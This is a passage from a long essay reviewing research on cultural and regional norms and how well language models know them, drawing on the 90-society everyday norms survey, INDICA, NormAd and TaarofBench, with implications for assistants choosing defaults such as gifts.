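When no country is specified, language models tend to answer questions about values much as Americans would, and when asked about India, they favour the customs of some regions over others. Their defaults are not always American, since Miao and colleagues found that models given no cue mostly answer in metric units. Still, an assistant that its developer considers neutral may be following American customs, and supporters of adaptation complain that this is unfair.

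Leibo and colleagues have a related worry that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could do more harm than good if it means one group imposing its values on others. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even if their members don't share goals. The problem is more serious when a default reaches many people. An aunt who always gives blankets affects one family, while a popular assistant with the same habit could affect millions. Since conventions rest on precedent, a default that starts as a way to avoid offence could eventually become the custom.

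Supporters of defaults reply that every agent has some default, even if nobody chose it, so the developer should choose it openly, have the agent state it, and make it easy to change. One of the Model Spec's examples shows how an agent might state a default. Before booking a user's business trip to London, the assistant lists the dates, hotel area and a $4,000 budget, and adds that it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights. The Manchester assistant could write: "I don't know the family's customs, so I've chosen a blanket, yellow paper and a short card. Tell me within the hour if you'd like something else." Unlike a question, this message doesn't need an answer, so the blanket still goes out if the principal is on a plane.

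Changing a default should also be easy. OpenAI promised in *Insights from global conversations* to make it easier for people to guide its models towards "local cultures and contexts". For presents, a lasting setting such as "do what I'd do for close friends, and play safe with everyone else" would cover most errands.

As with adaptation, the colleague gets no say. One way to take account of people like her is to let each country help choose its default. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) describes a reported project with G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, to fit ChatGPT to the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates. But most residents of the Emirates are foreign nationals, so a default based on Emirati custom would be wrong about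 many of the households it serves.

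## How well a place predicts what people find appropriate

Adapting to a place is worthwhile only if people there mostly agree with each other and differ from people elsewhere. An agent would gain little by working out which country it was in if British and Emirati hosts judged most behaviour alike, or if Emirati hosts disagreed with one another as much as with British ones. Etiquette guides can't show how much people agree, but several groups of researchers have asked people directly what they find appropriate, though only for some kinds of conduct.

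### Ninety societies, one questionnaire

The largest of these surveys is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson and colleagues carried out between July 2023 and May 2024 with 25,422 people in 90 societies. The researchers combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 cases. The behaviours were arguing, laughing, cursing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining, eating, resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party.

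Participants rated each case on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers coded from −2.5 to +2.5. Each person rated only a random selection of cases, so a society's average for one case comes from about 54 people, and occasionally from far fewer.

The samples don't represent whole populations. At least 55% of the participants were students, the average age was 27, and women outnumbered men by more than three to two. However, a society's answers on homosexuality, abortion and divorce correlated at 0.72 with those from representative surveys, and its answers on religious belief correlated at 0.81. The samples therefore reproduce known differences between societies fairly well, at least on values. The main results were similar when the researchers included only the 15,599 participants who passed the attention checks.

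Eriksson and colleagues found that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* gives the example of headphones, which people all over the world consider inappropriate at a funeral and appropriate on the street. A robot that knows it is at a funeral can therefore infer much about how to behave without knowing the country.

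In a later paper, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used the survey to test language models. A rough estimate from their error statistics is that differences between behaviours and situations account for about three quarters of the variation in the societies' average ratings, and differences between societies for about a quarter. Part of that quarter is chance, because some of the samples were small.

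Societies disagree more visibly about kissing and flirting. To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the researchers had to drop the kissing questions in Saudi Arabia and both the kissing and flirting questions in Kuwait. Students elsewhere rated how appropriate these acts were at a party or on a bus. Leaving these questions out probably makes the 90 societies look slightly more alike than they are.

The choice of behaviours has a similar effect. The researchers wanted acts that make sense in every society, such as eating, talking and crying, and asked local collaborators to report any that didn't. The survey has no questions about giving clocks as presents, wearing shoes indoors or refusing a second helping, and it could not have included a custom that exists in only a few societies. Its finding that societies are similar applies to behaviour in shared places, but much less clearly to the presents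 and dinners that an assistant helps with.

### Why the ratings differ

Eriksson and colleagues attribute many of the remaining differences to each society's moral priorities. They asked participants to choose between two wrongs, such as causing someone pain and being disloyal to their own kin. People who would rather be disloyal score higher on "individualistic morality", which puts protecting individuals above loyalty, authority and purity. Societies' scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

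The researchers also asked what someone who disapproved of each act would see as its main problem. The main options were that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense. People in high-scoring and low-scoring societies gave nearly the same answers, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. They agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and that reading a newspaper at the cinema makes no sense. The societies differed in how much each problem counted against the act.

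Societies with more individualistic morality were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but relatively strict about behaviour that bothers other people. The morality score accounted for 57% of the differences between societies in overall permissiveness. Each extra point on the score was associated with an average rating 0.28 points higher, so the model predicts that Swedes will rate the 150 cases about 0.9 points higher than Ethiopians do. That gap is noticeable on a scale five points long, but Sweden and Ethiopia are at opposite ends of the list, and the predicted gaps between most other pairs of societies are smaller.

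An agent could use this pattern to decide what it needs to know. The act itself explained 91% of the variation in how vulgar people judged behavior to be, but only 40% of the variation in how inconsiderate they judged it to be, because a laugh that disturbs people in a library is harmless in a park. An assistant drafting a risqué joke should therefore find out which society the reader belongs to, while a robot deciding how loudly to speak should first check its surroundings.

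Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, built a more general theory from the same components and used it to predict 76% of the variation in norms for 19 behaviours across 42 societies. That would let an agent estimate a norm that nobody has surveyed. But those 19 behaviours were morally contentious, and the theory doesn't explain why a clock is a bad present and a watch might not be, which requires knowing the pun involved.

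### Tight and loose societies

An older theory sorts societies by how strictly people enforce norms in general. In *Differences between tight and loose cultures*, Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011) call a society tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance of deviance, and loose if it has weak norms and high tolerance. They link tightness to threats a society has faced, such as high population density and scarce resources.

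Gelfand and colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. Participants rated 12 behaviours in 15 settings, including a bank, a lift and a doctor's surgery (Catt, 2011, *Study rates 'tight, 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries*). The researchers also measured tightness directly with six statements, including "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." Eriksson and colleagues later used the same 12 behaviours and 10 of the settings in their own study.

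Most of the variation in participants' answers was between people from the same nation, who were describing the same society. Knowt's *Tight and Loose Cultures Study Notes*, a student's summary of the paper, gives 13% as the share of variation between nations. Study notes are a weak source, but the other statistics in them lead to the same figure.

Tightness seems to be a lasting feature of a society. Eriksson and colleagues (2026) report that in the 26 societies both projects surveyed, scores from the early 2000s correlated at 0.71 with those from about twenty years later.

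For an agent, though, tightness mainly suggests how much people will mind a breach, not what counts as one. An assistant helping to choose a gift for someone in a tight society has a reason to be careful, but still doesn't know whether to avoid pears. A single setting for strictness would also be wrong about particular acts. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that societies that are stricter about talking at the cinema tend to be more relaxed about laughing in the park. A robot that became quieter everywhere in a "tight" country would be needlessly quiet in some places and perhaps still too loud in others.

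### How fast the norms change

Gelfand and colleagues collected their ratings between 2000 and 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues could compare 120 identical cases across two decades. The table shows how the average rating changed for eight of the twelve behaviours in 22 societies.

| Behaviour | Average change | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
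| Laughing | −0.19 | 41% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Listening on headphones | +0.48 | 96% |
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |

The paper's title describes norms as having become more permissive, but the overall shift was only 0.03 points because large movements in both directions mostly cancelled out. The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour as values grew more individualistic, but found the opposite. They suggest that people may have become more concerned about offending others, even if they personally mind such acts less.

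These changes show that an agent's information about norms can go out of date. For crying, the change over twenty years was nearly as large as the usual difference between two societies today, so an etiquette guide from 2003 could be as misleading about crying as a current guide to the wrong country. Most of the changes went the same way nearly everywhere, so a developer could correct many of them in a shared default without updating each country. The data come from different people at each time, so they can't show whether individuals changed their minds or younger people replaced older ones.

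### Five regions of India

A country may also be too large a unit. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Common to Whom?* with INDICA, a set of questions about everyday life in India. They recruited five people from each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central), all of whom had spent most of their lives there, and asked each of them the same 611 open questions. If at least four of the five people from a region gave equivalent answers, the researchers treated that as the region's answer.

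At least one region had an answer to 515 of the questions, and all five regions had an answer to 132. The five answers were the same on 52 of those 132 questions (39.4%).

One question was about the most common gift for new parents. People in the North named jewellery, those in the South named bangles, those in the East and West named clothes, and those in Central India named jewellery and sweets. If the colleague with the new baby lived in Chennai, an assistant following "Indian custom" might therefore choose a gift that is more common in Delhi or Kolkata.

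It probably wouldn't cause offence, however, because the question was what people usually give, and baby clothes may still be welcome in the North. INDICA measures descriptive norms (what people usually do), while the Global Study of Everyday Norms measures injunctive norms (what people approve of). People in two regions can approve of the same presents and still usually give different ones. This is one reason why India's regions look so different in INDICA while whole societies look so similar in the Global Study.

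The scoring was also strict, counting regions as agreeing only if their answers described exactly the same practice. "Silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers about fabric for celebrations, and North and Central India were scored as disagreeing about gifts for new parents because only one region's answer included sweets.

Five people are too few to establish what a region of several hundred million does. Suppose 70% of people in every region follow the same practice. The chance that at least four of five participants will name it is about 53%, and the chance that this happens in all five regions is about 4%. Many widespread practices will therefore have been missed by chance alone. Chance is less likely to explain the 80 questions on which all five regions reached an answer and the answers differed. If only 30% of a region follows a practice, the chance that at least four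 of five participants will name it is about 3%.

The participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment site, which favours English speakers with internet access. Including villagers might have increased the differences. The regions are also broad. "South" covers speakers of Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Telugu, who have different food and festivals. In the East, the five participants agreed on only 54% of the questions, compared with 69% in the West.

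How much the regions differ depends on the subject. All five gave the same answer to 22.6% of the questions on traffic and transport, 10.5% of those on personal relations, 6.0% on food, and 1.8% on festivals and rituals. These percentages are lower than 39.4%, apparently because they include questions that some regions had no agreed answer to. The order makes sense because traffic rules are national, while harvest festivals vary by region. Asked to name a harvest festival game, people in the South said the bull-taming contest Jallikattu and people in Central India said kite flying.

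Madhusudan and colleagues then gave the questions to eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and named the region each time. The models were fully correct on 13.4–20.9% of questions, and scored about 50% when partly correct answers earned half a mark. The lower figure understates what they knew. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 went wrong by adding too much. For example, when asked which colours people in West India avoid, models correctly mentioned black on auspicious holidays but also listed mourning periods and particular weekdays. An assistant that avoided everything on such a list would reject many presents that nobody minds.

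When the researchers didn't name a region and offered a choice of answers, every model favoured Central and North India. An unbiased model would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time. The models chose Central India's 25–29% of the time and the North's 22–26%, while most chose the East's and West's less than 20% of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues think this is because Hindi, the main language of Central and North India, dominates Indian text online, and because Bollywood films present those regions' customs as the national ones. There were only 79 of these questions, but all eight models showed the same bias. An assistant told only that a family is Indian is therefore likely to give answers based on Central or North Indian customs.

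For *IndoCulture* (2024), Koto, Mahendra and colleagues asked local people in eleven Indonesian provinces to write everyday situations, each with possible continuations, one of which fitted local custom. Larger models such as GPT-4 picked the fitting continuation more often when the prompt named the province.

### How often an average misjudges a person

An agent deals with an individual, so even an accurate average for the right region can be wrong about that person. The more people in the same society disagree, the more often this will happen.

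Two surveys give similar estimates of how much people in the same society differ in their ratings. In the 90-society survey, a typical person's ratings were about 0.9 points from the average of other people in their society, according to figures in the 2026 paper by Eriksson and colleagues. That implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 if the ratings follow a bell curve. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a separate survey of 555 Americans, and its margins of error also imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 after conversion to the same scale.

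For a given behaviour and situation, the average ratings of different societies have a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is smaller than the spread among individuals. Society therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings.

Suppose an assistant books a long bus journey for a guest and must decide whether to order a hot meal to eat on board. The average rating for eating on a bus is +0.6 in society A and −0.6 in society B. (These averages are invented, and the gap of 1.2 is larger than usual, since two societies picked at random would be about 0.7 apart.) The assistant orders the meal in A but not in B. With a standard deviation of 1.1 in each society, about 29% of people in A disapprove of eating on the bus, and about 29% of people in B approve. The assistant is therefore wrong about nearly three guests in ten, even though it knows both averages exactly.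 If one guest were picked at random from each society, the guest from B would be more tolerant of eating on the bus about 22% of the time.

The assistant still does better than it would by ignoring the society. If it ordered the meal for everyone, it would be wrong about 29% of guests from A and 71% of those from B, or half of them overall. How much it gains depends on where the two averages lie:

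| Average in A | Average in B | Wrong when following each society's average | Wrong when using one default for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | −0.6 | 29% | 50% |
| +0.35 | −0.35 | 38% | 50% |
| +1.2 | +0.5 | 23% | 23% |

In the last row, the societies differ as much as in the second, but most people in both approve of eating on the bus. The assistant therefore orders the meal whichever society the guest is from. Many everyday cases are probably like this, because societies largely agree on which acts are acceptable. The difference would matter if the assistant had to decide how carefully to check, since a guest from B is more than twice as likely to object (32% against 14%).

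The calculation may exaggerate how much people disagree, because some participants answered carelessly and some people give high ratings more readily than others, whatever they are rating. But the samples were mostly young and educated, and a whole population may be more varied.

The spread also varies greatly between acts. In the American survey, which used a 0-to-9 scale, the margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 0.25 for the act people agreed on most and about 3.4 for the act they agreed on least. An agent in the United States could rely on the national average for the first act but would learn very little from it about the second. A table of norms would be much more useful if it listed the spread beside each average, which etiquette guides don't do.

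None of this research compares households, and it contains little about generations. Eriksson and colleagues (2026) found that averages for students alone were almost identical to those for full samples (a correlation of 0.98). But most of the participants were students, so this is a weak test of whether students differ from other people, and it can't show what older generations think. Differences between households and generations presumably account for some of the wide variation within each society.

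### Which conduct depends on the place

For ordinary behaviour in public, the evidence favours a default that depends on the situation. In nearly any country, a robot should keep its voice down in a library or at a funeral, and can be livelier at a party. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad will probably find that ordinary acts are about as acceptable there as at home. An agent should therefore try to recognise the situation before it tries to identify people's nationality.

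Adapting to a particular society helps more when an act is intimate or coarse, such as flirting, swearing or kissing. The same probably applies to the tone of a joke on a card, although no survey covered cards. An agent that can't tell which society's norms apply loses little by leaving the joke out.

Presents, food and festivals are harder. The Indian results suggest that these customs vary within a country, so an assistant that adapts to the country may follow the customs of the wrong region, and language models tend to choose the same wrong regions each time. Adaptation works here only if the assistant knows the region and has reliable information about it. Otherwise it can ask the principal, or choose something ordinary in several regions, as baby clothes are in the East and West of India. The surveys don't show which presents would offend, which matters more to a cautious agent than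 which are most popular.

When people within a society differ widely, asking is the only policy that can do much better than going by the society's average. In the bus example, an assistant that knew the society perfectly was still wrong about 29% of guests, and asking "Would you like a hot meal on the journey?" would have given it the right answer for nearly all of them. The same is true of norms about shoes, bedrooms and drawers, which depend on the individual household, and no survey will ever include that household.

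## What language models know about norms in different societies

In the bus example, the assistant had exact ratings from each society for eating on board. A real assistant has no such ratings for most customs, so it relies on what its language model learned from training text. Researchers have tested that knowledge with quizzes and role-play, and more recently by asking models to predict survey results. Models can predict what Americans find appropriate more accurately than most individual Americans' own answers do, but they are poor at predicting which societies mind an act more.

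### Quizzes about etiquette

Early tests consisted of direct questions about customs, such as whether it's acceptable to eat with the left hand in India. One was EtiCor, a corpus of etiquette that Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi published in 2023. A model may answer such a question correctly because its training data included an etiquette guide, and still fail to identify when a character in a story breaks the same rule.

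*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested models on short stories. GPT-4 wrote the stories from etiquette rules in the Cultural Atlas, the Australian website described earlier. In some stories a character follows the rule, in others the character breaks it, and in the rest the rule is irrelevant. The model being tested must say whether the character's behaviour is acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "neutral". After several rounds of checks, 2,633 stories remained, covering eating, visiting, gifts and basic etiquette in 75 countries.

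The stories never name the country. The researchers supply that separately, at one of three levels of detail. In one story, Michael eagerly finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model receives one of the following:

- **Country:** Egypt.
- **Country and value:** Egypt, plus "respect and appreciation for the host's effort in meal preparation and presentation".
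- **Rule:** guests should leave a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation.

The right answer is "no". The value doesn't help much here, because Michael was trying to show appreciation.

The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would get about a third right. Given only the country, the best models scored 51–56%. Adding the value raised this to 59–63%. Given the rule itself, a model only has to compare the story with the rule, which it can do without any knowledge of Egypt. At this level, the best models score below 82% in the paper's abstract, but GPT-4 scores 87.6% in the main text. The abstract probably leaves GPT-4 out, since the next best model, Mistral-7B, scored 81.8%. Leaving it out makes sense because GPT-4 had helped to write and check the stories, which may have given it an advantage.

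People scored 95.6% when given the rule and 91.6% when given the country and value. The 91.6% figure comes from graduate students in India, China and South Korea, who each judged 12 stories about their own country. It shows that locals can answer the questions, but not that an ordinary person would beat a model across 75 countries.

Models did best when the character had followed the rule and were worse at spotting breaches. On the "neutral" stories, the leading models averaged only 42% even when given the rule, while people scored 98%. Rao and colleagues suspect that models are too inclined to agree. An assistant that asks its own model questions such as "Is a clock an acceptable present here?" may therefore get "yes" too often.

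The labels may explain part of this. In one story set in Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of his meal to another friend who arrives. The rule given with the story is that guests may compliment food whether or not they like it. The intended answer is "neutral" because the rule is irrelevant, but a model's answering "yes" is little evidence that it misunderstands Mexican manners.

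Models scored lowest on gifts, and giving them the rule didn't help some of them much. The researchers attribute this to the detail in gift rules, which cover wrapping, number and colour. The strongest models also did better on English-speaking countries than on the group the researchers call "African-Islamic", which includes Saudi Arabia. Larger models and better training raised scores mainly for the countries where scores were already higher.

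The answer key contains errors. Paid annotators checked a sample of 300 stories and, on average, endorsed 84.2% of the links between the guide, the rule, the story and the label. The key also depends on what the Cultural Atlas's mostly Australia-based informants regard as typical, so a model could lose marks for describing current practice in Cairo more accurately than the guide does.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused these stories as one of 15 tests for 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When adapting existing datasets, the researchers removed trivially easy items and corrected for models' tendency to favour answers in certain positions. In one item, Tom puts a gift on a table at a housewarming party without unwrapping it, and the model has to judge his behaviour by the norms of a named country.

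The models' average score on these cultural questions was only 44% higher than guessing, compared with 161% higher on questions about what other people believe. If guessing gets a third of the cultural questions right, the average score was about 48%. That score isn't comparable with the earlier results, because the easy items had been removed and the 18 models included some small and old ones. But it doesn't suggest that the quiz has become easy for newer models.

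### When the right answer is to refuse

An assistant that answers messages for its principal has to write a suitable reply, which takes more than judging a story. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests this with taarof, the Iranian system of courtesy in which people refuse offers they mean to accept. Its test, TaarofBench, has 450 short role-plays, which native Persian speakers reviewed.

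In one role-play, the model is an employee whose boss gets up to pour coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. About 70% of the role-plays call for such taarof. In the rest, taarof would be a mistake. For example, a chief executive shouldn't refuse when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers her some. GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected behaviour and marked it right or wrong. Its marks matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

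The researchers tested five models, most of them from 2024, and gave 30 of the role-plays to 33 people.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage Persian speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. A model with no knowledge of taarof would accept the tea, so the good scores in the last column aren't evidence that the models can recognize when taarof is out of place. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text, scored 40.7% where taarof was expected. That was slightly below the original Llama 3, so more Persian text alone didn't teach it the custom.

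An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Iranian expectations where taarof was due. In many of the failures, the model graciously accepted an offer it should first have declined. This suggests that general politeness may not be a safe default, at least in settings where courtesy follows a set routine.

Translating the role-plays into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score on those where taarof was expected from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, Llama 3 about 13 and Dorna 11. The larger models must therefore have known more about taarof than their English replies suggested. But some of the gain might come from models being more deferential in Persian generally, which would look like knowledge of taarof on these role-plays but cause mistakes on those where it isn't expected.

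Naming the country had a much smaller effect. Removing "in Iran" from the English version barely affected the three larger models, though Llama 3's score fell by almost 12 points. An assistant that deals with an Iranian host in English may therefore gain little from being told where the host lives.

Models gave some correct replies for bad reasons. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but told her that sharing food was inappropriate "especially given our genders". Taarof did not require this explanation, which would probably have offended the co-worker more than accepting immediately. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also followed the custom more often with women than with men, by 13 to 14 points, although the expected behaviour was the same for both.

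The models did best on gifts in TaarofBench but worst on gifts in NormAd. The two tests cover different skills. TaarofBench covers how to respond when someone offers a present, and refusing at first is also customary in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette, so it probably appears often in the models' training data. NormAd includes details such as the right number and colour of presents. An assistant could therefore respond fairly well to the colleague's "you really shouldn't have" and still choose wrapping paper in the wrong colour.

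Models can learn taarof. In role-plays held back for testing, twelve worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6% when taarof was expected. Fine-tuning on good replies had a similar effect (59.0%). Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised the score to 79.5%, close to native speakers' score. It also raised the score when taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

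The training and test role-plays came from the same collection, and GPT-4 both wrote some of the training replies and graded the results, so the method may work less well in real conversations. Teaching one custom of one country also took hundreds of examples, and a developer would need to repeat the work for every other custom.

### Predicting what Americans think

Everyday norms are often a matter of degree, which a quiz with right and wrong answers can't capture. Strimling and colleagues used a finer test, based on the survey mentioned earlier in which 555 Americans rated everyday acts from 0 to 9. The survey covered 555 cases, which combined 37 behaviours, such as whistling or taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a lift or a family dinner. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating for every case, then compared its typical error with how far each participant's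 own ratings were from the average.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Participants could answer only in whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates in the same way, the models still outperformed at least 96% of participants.

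This is impressive, but the models predicted the average rating, while participants gave their own opinions. Someone who dislikes selfies in bars, but knows that most people don't mind them, would be counted as wrong for answering honestly. The researchers reply that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting what society accepts, not their own preferences. That is partly true, but a fairer test would also ask people to predict the average, as the researchers suggest.

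The models also made similar mistakes. All four rated kissing at the cinema as much more acceptable than Americans did, perhaps because films and novels make it look normal. They also rated mumbling at the cinema as less acceptable than Americans did, though the researchers point out that it is the considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church, possibly because they interpreted this as reading a novel rather than a hymn book. An agent that checks its judgment with a second model may therefore get the same wrong answer.

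### Two ways to be wrong about ninety societies

A year after the American study, three of the same researchers tested whether models know how societies differ. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings from their survey of 90 societies. In a typical request, they named a society and asked how its people would rate arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Each model answered five times for each case in each society, and the researchers averaged the answers.

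A model can misjudge how large the differences between societies are, or which societies are stricter. The table shows invented ratings for eating on a bus, with estimates from three imaginary models.

| | Survey | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −0.90 | −0.45 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Society B | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| Society C | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
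| Society D | +0.90 | +0.45 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Compression | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Compression is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A value of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much across societies as the survey averages do, and a value below 1 means the model makes societies look too similar. The correlation measures how well the model matches the pattern of differences between societies, regardless of their size. Model X gets the pattern right, but its differences are half as large as the survey's. Model Y's differences are the right size, but it assigns them to the wrong societies. Model Z gets both the pattern and the size wrong.

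An assistant using Model X would still order the hot meal in C and D and leave it out in A and B. With Model Z, it would order the meal in B, where people disapprove of it, and leave it out in D, where people are happiest with it.

The four real models resemble Model Z:

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation across cases within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
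| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

On average, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and they were poor at judging which societies were stricter. The researchers first noticed this underestimation in GPT-5. Before testing the other three models, they registered a prediction that those models would show it too, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

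The last column shows how well a model ranks the 150 cases within one society, such as whether people there mind shouting at a funeral more than laughing at a party. A model can do very well on this without knowing anything particular about the society, which is how the same models can seem so knowledgeable.

If behaviours and situations account for about three quarters of the variation, as estimated earlier, then by a rough calculation a list of worldwide averages would correlate with a typical society's ratings at about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) or slightly more. The four models did no better, even though the researchers had told them which society to consider.

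The American study measured only this kind of accuracy, because it covered one society. A model can therefore score high in that study and still have a low correlation across societies. Quizzes can also hide this weakness. A model that answered that people disapprove of shouting at funerals in every society would be correct for all 90 societies without capturing any of the differences between them.

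The models also outperformed fewer people in the larger survey. In an average society, GPT-5 came closer to the average rating than 55% of respondents did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. GPT-5's figure ranged from 5% in one society to 94% in another. The figures were lower partly because all four models tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points. The models also exaggerated the differences between cases within a society and understated the differences between societies.

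### Where the models know more

The results behind these averages varied widely by behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models. In general, the models predicted differences between societies best for acts that people consider vulgar.

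The behaviours the models were most accurate about weren't simply those on which societies differed most. An assistant can put some trust in its model's estimate of a country's norms when deciding whether to include a risqué joke on a card, but it should put much less in the model's estimate of where people mind a phone call on the bus. Eriksson and colleagues are cautious about explaining this pattern because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

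Estimates were also more accurate for richer and more developed countries. The correlation between a country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index and the size of a model's errors was between −0.52 and −0.77. Most of this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms are and how strongly its people distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable acts. Models are more accurate for societies whose norms are close to the world average, so the greater amount of training text about rich countries may explain little of the link.

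The models also reproduced more of each society's departure from the world average in Asian societies (26–44%) than in Western ones (18–29%). If models simply knew the West best, the Western figures should be higher.

When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But these default estimates weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 sets, depending on the model. An agent that uses its model's default is therefore following the model's estimate of American norms, which may not suit Americans either.

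Models are also poor at estimating how norms have changed. The researchers asked four models to estimate what people in 26 societies would have said twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with those between the two surveys. Guessing that every act had become more acceptable would have given the right direction in 56% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 65%, but the other three were right in only 46–52%. These models can't be relied on to identify when an old etiquette guide is out of date.

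### How far the survey can be trusted

Some of these errors could come from the survey's sample. Most respondents were students, so a model might describe a country correctly and still not match their ratings. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students instead of people in general. The correlation between its estimates and the students' actual ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

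Small samples also add noise, so even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.90 with the survey averages. The models still look poor after correcting for noise in both the survey averages and the models' estimates, which raises their correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40 and their compression to between 0.47 and 0.54. More importantly, the survey left out gift-giving and table manners, so it doesn't measure how well the same models would compare societies on those.

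The researchers also ran the models with different settings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did some reasoning before they answered, while GPT-5.4 did not, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.4 knows less than the older GPT-5. But it gives no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong question

Models may make societies look alike because they never learned the differences, or because the prompts don't bring out what they learned. Eriksson and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters because developers can fix a bad prompt quickly but can't easily supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

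The results on kissing and flirting suggest that the models lack knowledge of local norms. People write about public kissing in travel guides, novels and newspapers, and often mention where it causes offence. Hardly anybody writes about how acceptable it is to read a newspaper in a restaurant in Benin, so a model has little to learn from. Changing the prompt didn't help much. When the researchers asked directly how appropriate an act was, or used a scale from 0 to 100, every model still underestimated the differences between societies.

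TaarofBench gives the best evidence for the other explanation, since Persian prompts and a dozen examples brought out knowledge that the models hadn't shown in English. The results from Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, also fit this explanation, because models produced more relevant norms when they had to list norms before answering.

Prompting in local languages had a weaker effect in the larger survey. The researchers repeated part of their test for 16 societies, using the languages people there had taken the survey in. The average correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates also varied more between societies, which removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, but estimates that vary more aren't always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's compression improved from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

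Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a useful test because people in both took the survey in the same Arabic translation. None of the four models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. A language can cue a model to customs its speakers share, but it doesn't indicate which of two Arabic-speaking countries is stricter.

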